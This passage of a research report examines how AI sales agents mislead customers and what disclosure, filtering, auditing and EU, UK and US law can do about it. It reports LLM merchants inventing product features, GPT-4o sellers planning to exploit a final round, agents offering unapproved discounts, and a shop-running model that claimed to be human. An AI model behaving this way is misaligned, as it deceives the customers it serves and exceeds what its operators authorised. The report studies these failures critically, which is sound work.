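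The basic rates are also inconsistent. With one message per session, the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of messages with one, but for GPT-5 the paper reports 94 per cent of sessions and 64 per cent of messages. It is reasonable to believe that these models exaggerated without being asked, but not to rely on the exact rates.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated marketplaces built from the catalogues of real brands. Language models acting as merchants saw their rivals' listings and some of their own product's true features, then wrote a listing. They were told to be honest, but when they were under pressure to compete, the full product record did not support 63 to 80 per cent of what they added. The pressure came from selling nearly the same product as their rivals, and merchants with a distinctive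 product invented very little.

These percentages are less bad than they sound because they cover only the features that merchants added. The merchants could not see the remaining true features, so anything they added was a guess, and the honest choice was to add nothing. But a merchant that guesses that a jacket is waterproof still misleads buyers as much as one that lies about it.

Yang and colleagues tried six versions of the instruction, including a polite request, a strict order and an ethical appeal. Only a warning that the merchant would lose its reputation if it lied made a large difference, and only for two of the four models. When merchants were told to win at all costs, the warning brought GPT-4.1-mini down to 48 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 43 per cent, while Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 72 per cent and Gemma-3-27B at 81 per cent.

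Using models as buyers won't correct the problem of false claims. Four models playing the buyer compared an honest listing with one that had invented features for the same product, and they nearly always preferred the one with invented features. This was a sensible choice, because they couldn't tell which features were real. Human shoppers would often have the same problem.

### Reputation, warranties and price pressure

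The tall customers in the example above could punish the shop by returning their chairs. Online marketplaces rely on ratings for the same purpose. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether ratings are enough when GPT-4o plays every buyer and seller. A seller could deliver a good product or a poor one and describe either as good. The platform fixed the prices, so a seller's profit on a product described as good depended only on honesty:

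| What the seller does | Profit per sale |
|---|---|
| Delivers a good product | $4 |
| Delivers a poor product | $6 |
| Delivers a poor product with a warranty, and the buyer challenges it | −$2 |

The warranty (the paper calls it a warrant) is a deposit of $8 that the seller can choose to put down. A buyer who suspects a false description pays $1 to challenge it and receives the deposit if the description was false. If buyers challenge a share p of false descriptions, a lying seller with a warranty earns on average

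profit = 6 − 8p

Once p exceeds one in four, this is less than the $4 the seller earns by being honest, so buyers don't have to challenge every lie. The seller can still lie without offering a warranty, but the missing warranty gives buyers a reason to be suspicious.

With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales per run were deceptive, or about 13 per cent. When sellers could also offer warranties, this fell to 14 out of 462, or 3 per cent, and sellers' total profit rose by about a third because buyers bought more. When questioned before they acted, all the sellers described plans to exploit the final round, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. But lying paid $2 more per sale throughout, so a seller maximising only immediate profit would have lied far more often than 13 per cent of the time.

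Lei and colleagues then sent the sellers messages about rising platform fees, debts or a price war. With warranties, deceptive sales averaged 0 under fee pressure and 1 under debt pressure, but 8 in the price war, close to the 9.8 with ratings alone. They attribute the higher figure to a price war squeezing the profit from honest selling. But prices never changed in the simulation. The sellers reacted only to a message about a price war, so the result is some evidence of how easily a message can influence GPT-4o, but little evidence about real competition.

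The comparison is also weak because each figure comes from five runs that varied widely. With ratings alone, there were far fewer deceptive sales under each of the three kinds of pressure than in the original runs without pressure. The sellers under pressure could also talk to one another, unlike those in the original runs, so the comparison mixes the effects of pressure and communication.

A warranty works only if somebody can establish the truth. Yang and colleagues looked for a penalty that a marketplace could base on complaints alone. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so their rule ignores a complaint rate of up to 7.5 per cent. Above that, the seller's rating r, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by

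drop in rating = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

where c sets the overall strength. The middle term makes the penalty 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest, on the assumption that buyers check the claims of trusted sellers less closely. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty for every complaint.

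The penalty protected buyers by sending them to other merchants, but on its own it barely changed what the dishonest merchants wrote. They became more honest only when they also received a note after each fall in their rating. The note asked them to reconsider whatever they had just changed, but did not mention honesty. When the merchants had both the note and a memory of earlier penalties, the share of invented claims fell to 16 per cent for Gemma and 20 per cent for Llama.

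This suggests that market forces may not stop a sales agent from making false claims. A model learns from losing customers only if someone feeds the loss back to it and the model connects it with its own claims. The simulation also assumes that misled buyers complain much more often than satisfied ones. That may be true when a "waterproof" jacket leaks, but a buyer may never find out that "organic" cotton was not organic.

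The audit in the Javo trial suggests that real sales agents with the shop's own product data can be far more accurate than these simulated merchants.

### Discounts that the seller never approved

Unlike a false claim, which mainly hurts the customer, an invented discount mainly hurts the seller. Su and colleagues report that sales agents in SalesLLM occasionally offered discounts that were not in their product information, despite explicit instructions to keep to it. They don't say how often this happened or which models did it. They believe the agents were trying to get more sales. The benchmark's scoring gives agents little reason not to invent discounts, because a discount pleases the simulated customer and has no downside for the agent.

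A discount invented by the agent can make a real shop lose money on a sale. If the shop earns €40 on a €280 chair, an invented discount of 20 per cent takes €56 off the price and turns the profit into a loss of €16. If the agent learns from orders rather than profit, this sale will still count as a success.

Models also give things away when told to make money, so a sales target is not the only cause of unauthorised offers. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the safety-testing firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions as saying "Your task is to generate profits". Staff talked the model into giving them discount codes and free items, and into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic also reports that the model at one point claimed to be a human wearing a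 blue blazer. The company concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a business.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had better margins, but staff could still exploit the model's eagerness to please. Anthropic had added a second AI agent as chief executive to approve the shop's strategy. According to The Decoder, discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. Anthropic made other changes at the same time, so the second agent may not account for all of the drop.

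The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom. Wilkins reports in Futurism that the machine ended up offering everything at "ZERO COST", and the team stopped the trial after three weeks.

These trials are a useful addition to the simulations because they involved real goods and real people. But the customers were colleagues who enjoyed tricking the machine, and most shoppers don't try that hard. The trials also suggest that an agent may invent a discount to win an order, or give in to a customer who asks for one because its developer trained it to be helpful to whoever is talking to it. Rewarding profit instead of orders would help with the first cause but not necessarily with the second.

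False promises have also reached ordinary customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had booked flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which airline policy did not allow. The conversation took place in 2022, before companies widely used language models for customer service, and the chatbot gave customers information rather than trying to sell. The case still shows that an error about a policy can affect a purchase as much as a false claim about the product.

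### Pressure and vulnerable customers

Training can spread pressure just as it can spread false claims. If asking for the order a fourth time wins a few more sales and the agent isn't penalised for annoying customers, training on orders favours asking again. The follow-up test with the fitness tracker shows that pressure can also backfire, but an agent learns this only if its customers can lose patience.

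There is much less evidence about how pressure from a sales agent affects people who are old, ill, lonely or in debt. The payday-loan tests used simulated users, so nobody took out a loan. The elderly parents who paid on impulse on the matchmaking platform had dealt with human salespeople. El and Zou's second set of simulated customers included some aged up to 70 and some with low incomes, but the paper doesn't report whether the trained pitches worked better on these customers than on the others.

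A shop could easily miss such harm in its usual figures. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 buyers are vulnerable, and pressure raises their return rate from 4 to 24 per cent. Total returns would then rise only from 40 to 44 per 1,000, which most shops would put down to chance. To find the harm, the shop would have to look at refunds, complaints and repeated refusals separately for the customers most at risk, and it often won't know who they are.

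## Disclosure, technical safeguards and the law

Refunds and complaints come too late to stop a customer from buying the wrong chair. Other protections apply earlier, such as telling her that she is talking to a language model or blocking a bad reply before she reads it. The law can require such protections and punish a seller who misleads her anyway.

### Telling customers that they are talking to an AI

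Customers who know that the seller is an AI can decide how far to trust it, and in the best-known experiment they were much less likely to buy. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls followed a fixed structure and, according to Tannenbaum, offered loan renewals. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

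If proficient workers sold 100 loans, a chatbot that did not identify itself would also sell about 100, inexperienced workers about 25, and a chatbot that identified itself about 20. Customers were curt with the chatbot when it identified itself and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

This gives sellers a strong reason to hide the AI. Suppose 1,000 calls from a hidden chatbot bring in 50 sales that earn €40 each, or €2,000. If disclosure cuts sales by four-fifths, the seller earns €400. Disclosure is then more profitable only if hiding the AI would cost the seller more than €1,600 in fines and lost trust. Some sellers do hide it. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes an AI voice called Daniel that phoned a journalist, tried to start a conversation about property sales and did not say at first that it was an AI.

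Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced sales less when the chatbot identified itself later or the customer had used AI before. Late disclosure helps the seller at the expense of the customer, who hears the pitch before learning that it came from a chatbot.

The calls predate current language models, and newer evidence suggests a smaller loss. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a freight platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 Chinese truck drivers. Disclosure at the start made drivers about 11 per cent less likely to respond, but the platform was offering them work rather than selling to them. Filler words and interjections made the drivers more responsive, even after disclosure. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from Universidade Católica Portuguesa, advises sellers to disclose the AI first and then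 win customers over with emojis, humour and personalisation.

Tannenbaum's live trial also suggests that disclosure need not greatly reduce sales. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant and still matched the human staff, with a conversion rate of 11.26 per cent among visitors who chatted. If disclosure had cut this rate by 79.7 per cent, Javo would have converted 55 per cent of its chats without it, which is hard to believe. The trial didn't test Javo without disclosure, so it can't show how much disclosure affected sales. Website visitors also choose to start a chat, while the loan customers received a call they may not have wanted.

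A direct test of how disclosure affects sales would have a language model make sales calls and tell a random half of the customers that it is an AI. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a related trial in which a language model phones people to arrange appointments for a technology company. Some of these people are also given a reason for using AI, so the trial tests how best to introduce an AI caller more than the effect of disclosure itself.

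### Telling customers what the AI is trying to do

A customer can know that she is talking to an AI without knowing its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested these two kinds of disclosure separately. In their experiment, 1,500 UK adults saw different notices but talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy.

| Notice | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
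|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had no detectable effect, probably because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Almost 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The fuller notice halved the effect, but it may work less well in a shop. It quoted the chatbot's instruction to conceal its goal, which would make most people suspicious, and the experiment can't separate the quotation's influence from that of the rest of the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point to earlier research in which disclosure added little when the intention to persuade was already obvious. Shoppers expect a furniture shop's agent to sell furniture, but they are less likely to know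 that it has instructions to promote one particular chair.

Even specific warnings don't always work. Most readers in the book experiment still chose a sponsored book after seeing a warning and "Sponsored" labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot that tells its users what they want to hear. A plain AI label changed nothing. A warning about the flattery slightly lowered trust but had little effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

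An interface that exposes a model's manipulative tactics was more successful. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), it significantly reduced how far the model changed participants' beliefs. It also made them doubt the model's good faith more than its competence. By the end of the study, after participants had learned about the manipulation, their trust in AI in general had fallen, whether or not they had used the interface. People who learn that a dishonest seller's AI manipulated them may therefore also trust honest sellers' AI less.

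Few sellers will volunteer that they profit from an AI's recommendations. Tannenbaum's *ChatGPT Can't Sell* cites a finding by Farmer and Harding (2026) that clear signs of a profit motive can lower what people will pay for a product when an AI, rather than a person, recommends it.

### Checking offers before the customer sees them

Disclosure relies on the customer to be careful, whereas a filter can stop some bad replies from reaching her. In Tannenbaum's trial, a filter checked every price, discount and policy statement against the website's data before the customer saw it.

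Some unapproved offers still got through. Javo and GPT-5.2 had the same filter and list of approved offers, but auditors found three unapproved offers by GPT-5.2 and none by Javo. They read a random sample of 2,000 conversations with each agent, plus any that customers or software had flagged. Even with none found in a sample of 2,000, Javo's true rate could be about 0.15 per cent, or nearly 700 of its 452,000 conversations.

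Tannenbaum also used software to check for unauthorised offers every week and paused an agent if they appeared in more than 0.1 per cent of its conversations on a site. The pauses affected two sites for a total of five days, but Tannenbaum doesn't say which agent was responsible. Each agent had only about 200 conversations a week on an average site, so a single unauthorised offer would have exceeded the limit.

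Limiting what the agent can do is safer than checking what it writes. In the trial, the agents could search the catalogue, check availability and add an item to the cart, but they had no tool for changing a price. If an agent promised a customer 15 per cent off, the customer would still see the full price at checkout. This protects the shop's profit better than it protects the customer, who may have spent half an hour choosing a chair because of the discount. The shop may also have to honour the promise, since a tribunal has made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake.

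Both agents were also instructed to hand a customer over to a person whenever the customer asked for one or wanted something outside the agent's job. Handover helps with unusual questions that no filter covers. But a human conversation cost more than fifty times as much as one with Javo, so a shop has a reason to make it hard to reach a person. Tannenbaum's auditors looked for ignored requests, but the published results don't include the number found.

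### What auditors look for

Auditors read the whole conversation, so they can catch problems that a filter misses. Tannenbaum's auditors checked for claims that the website's data did not support, invented popularity, evasive answers to "are you a real person?" and further sales attempts after a clear refusal. In one of their examples of false scarcity, an agent says only two hotel rooms are left when 14 are available.

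The auditors found false scarcity, false urgency or invented popularity in 0.01 per cent of Javo's messages and 0.05 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Each random sample had about 8,000 messages, so this is roughly one message from Javo and four from GPT-5.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditors also read 1,000 conversations with human staff, but Tannenbaum doesn't report how often the staff broke the same rules, so readers can't tell whether Javo was more honest than the people it might replace.

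The audit's categories also omit how the models in the book experiment played down the alternatives. To detect this, auditors would have to compare how the agent describes different products and know which ones earn the shop more.

### What 86 per cent accuracy means

People can't read millions of conversations, so researchers are testing software that flags suspicious ones. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, had a language model write 630 conversations. In a third of them the user asked for a recommendation, in another third the chatbot recommended a product unprompted, and in the rest it recommended nothing. GPT-4 sorted 86.44 per cent correctly when given one example of each kind, and 65.4 per cent without examples. A much smaller program sorted 78.63 per cent correctly and could run on a shopper's own device, which would keep the conversations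 private.

The software detects unrequested recommendations, which are often harmless. A shop assistant who suggests socks to someone buying shoes has done nothing unfair. A regulator would need software that recognises false or aggressive selling, which is harder to define.

Even with a better definition, most of the software's alarms would be false at this accuracy, because real violations are much rarer than one conversation in three. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 conversations contain a violation, and the software is right 86.44 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a violation. It would correctly flag about 86 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,342.

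| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 86 | 1,342 | 1,428 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 8,558 | 8,572 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The share of flags that are correct is

correct flags / all flags = 86 / 1,428 = 6 per cent

About 94 per cent of the flagged conversations would be innocent. If only 0.1 per cent of conversations contained a violation, more than 99 per cent of the flags would be wrong. Fining sellers automatically for flagged conversations would be unreasonable, because most of the fines would be for innocent conversations.

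But the same software could be very useful to auditors. By reading the 1,428 flagged conversations, they would find 86 of the 100 violations, compared with about 14 if they read the same number at random. Sellers could also learn what the software looks for and train their agents to avoid it, a risk that Deol and colleagues acknowledge.

### Separating advice from promotion

Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping recommendations separate from commercial aims, instead of trying to detect an agent that mixes the two. In the furniture shop, one model could choose chairs without data on which ones earn the most. Separate software could then add a labelled promotion below the answer, much as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT.

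Salvi and colleagues leave testing this to future work, and a shop could get around it. A model trained on past orders could have learned which products the shop prefers without seeing a profit figure. The shop could also leave an unprofitable chair out of the catalogue. Salvi and colleagues also propose independent audits of the agents' instructions and behaviour, and limits on the persuasive techniques they may use. An audit of the instructions alone would find an order to promote a sponsor but would miss a bias the model learned in training.

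Online marketplaces can also penalise sellers based on complaints, as in the simulation by Yang and colleagues. To spare honest sellers, the marketplace has to know how many complaints they typically receive. It estimates that number from the sellers with the fewest complaints, so the method could fail if most sellers lie.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers a system only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, and if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A seller therefore can't excuse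 an agent's deception just by saying that the agent learned it from sales data.

The ban requires significant harm, which excludes most ordinary selling. *Recital 29*, a passage of the Act that explains the ban, counts serious damage to a person's finances as significant harm. An agent that lies to sell an unaffordable loan to someone in debt could well cause such damage. A lie about the height limit of a €280 chair probably wouldn't, especially if the customer can return it. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

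These bans apply to both the company that supplies the agent and the shop that uses it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required AI systems to tell people they are talking to an AI. This duty applied on schedule, although amendments from July 2026 delay other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) name e-commerce chatbots among the systems the duty covers.

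The customer has to get the notice by her first interaction with the agent. Calling the agent an "assistant" or mentioning AI only in the terms and conditions is not enough. On the telephone, the agent should say at the start that it is an AI. It also has to answer honestly if the customer asks later, and the Commission expects reminders in riskier cases, such as financial advice and insurance. A company can skip the notice if it is obvious that the agent is an AI, but not when the agent is open to the general public, because some users may be children, elderly or unfamiliar with AI.

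The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops the agent or puts it on the market under its own name. A shop is a provider if it builds its own agent, or if it retrains an existing system and offers it under its own brand. If the shop uses another company's finished product without changing it, the other company has to build in the notice. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

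The Commission also expects agents to say for whom they are acting. This is useful when an agent contacts someone on a company's behalf, but it discloses less than the notice that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. An agent can truthfully say that it works for a furniture shop without revealing that its instructions favour the most profitable chair. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

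### Unfair-practices law in the EU and the UK

The false height limit is a much easier case under ordinary consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids sellers from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, either by making a false statement or by leaving out something important. A misleading practice is unlawful if it is likely to make an average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Nobody has to prove significant harm or intent to deceive.

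The directive also forbids aggressive selling, which includes harassment and undue influence, and it bans some practices outright. An agent may not rush a customer by falsely saying that an offer is about to end, or keep sending unwanted sales messages. The shop is responsible for what its employees and software say in its name. The AI Act adds to these rules without replacing them, so a shop that tells customers they are talking to an AI can still break consumer law.

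The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules on unfair practices, which took effect in April 2025. They cover misleading claims, important omissions and aggressive selling. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a company has broken them and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The rules do not specifically require companies to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Hiding this could still be a misleading omission if knowing it would matter to an average customer's decision, and the loan experiment suggests that it sometimes does.

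It is harder to say when selective advice becomes unlawful. A shop doesn't have to recommend its rivals' chairs or explain its profit margins to every customer. But if its agent claims to have found the best chair for a customer's back when it actually picked the most profitable one, the claim may be misleading. A regulator would probably need the agent's instructions as well as the conversation to prove this.

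### Rules in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether a person or an AI carries them out. A company may not use an agent to make false claims that would matter to a reasonable customer. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this broad power alone. It can seek fines when a company knowingly breaks a specific rule, such as the 2024 rule against fake reviews and testimonials.

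The FTC's best-known case about an AI sales tool concerned how the tool was marketed, not what it said to customers. Brandrums, a company blog, reports that in March 2026 the FTC announced an $18 million judgment and a ban that stops Air AI and its owners from marketing business opportunities. Air AI had sold voice agents as a replacement for salespeople and made deceptive claims about what buyers could earn. The FTC suspended most of the judgment because the company couldn't pay it.

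The liability of companies that only supply the technology is less settled, so it is easier to take action against a shop that publishes fake reviews than against the company whose software generated them. In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews, but the agency withdrew the resulting order in December 2025.

Other US rules deal with AI voices and hidden bots.

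| Rule | What a seller may not do | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission ruling, 2024 | Make sales calls with an AI-generated voice without the person's prior consent | The caller, and often the company it calls for |
| California's bot law, in force since 2019 | Use a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale | Whoever uses the bot, but not the platform that hosts it |
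| Utah's AI law, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025 | Deny or evade the use of AI when a customer clearly asks | The business, which can't blame the AI for a false statement |
| Maine's chatbot law, passed in 2025 | Let a chatbot pass for a human to a reasonable consumer without a clear notice | The business that uses the chatbot |

The rule on calls may be the most expensive one to break, because people can sue for $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Ten thousand unlawful calls could cost at least $5 million. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the Commission's reading of the law, so a court could disagree with it about what the law requires of AI callers.

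The state laws are weaker than the EU's. Sellers break California's 2019 law only if they intend to deceive, and in Utah an AI agent often doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI until the customer asks. *AI Disclosure in Customer Service* (Gomez, 2026) also lists California's AB 1609 among the rules companies should consider when they write their notices.

### Whether existing consumer law is enough

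The case for relying on existing law is that it already covers the worst behaviour. False claims, fake deadlines and harassment are illegal whether or not an AI is involved, and the Air Canada case shows that a company can't easily avoid responsibility for what its chatbot says. General rules also don't need rewriting each time the technology changes. New notices could do more harm than good if customers stop reading them, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". They could also put people off useful advice. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the fuller notice made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, an effect that would hurt honest health campaigns as well as dishonest ones.

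Supporters of stricter rules can reply that a ban does little if nobody notices violations. Most readers in the book experiment didn't realise the model was steering them, so they would have had no reason to complain. Someone who overpays by €20 is also unlikely to sue, even if a million others overpaid too. The shop holds the transcripts and the agent's instructions, and a customer who sees only her own conversation can't tell whether the agent gives everyone the same advice.

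Leaving disclosure to companies may not work. Gomez cites a survey by the communications company Twilio in which 76 per cent of consumers wanted an AI agent to identify itself at the start, but only 32 per cent of businesses made this a priority.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the law to require disclosure of a persuasive AI's objective. They would base the requirement on EU political advertising rules, which make advertisers name the sponsor and explain how they target people. Because a company could write a vague or misleading notice, they argue that notices should be binding and open to audit.

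Existing law seems adequate for false claims and pressure, if regulators can find them. The argument for new rules is stronger for selective advice, where each statement may be true and the evidence is in the agent's instructions. Requiring companies to keep transcripts and instructions and show them to regulators on request would help with both problems, without relying on customers to read another notice. But it would mean storing a lot of private conversations, including what customers say about their health and money.
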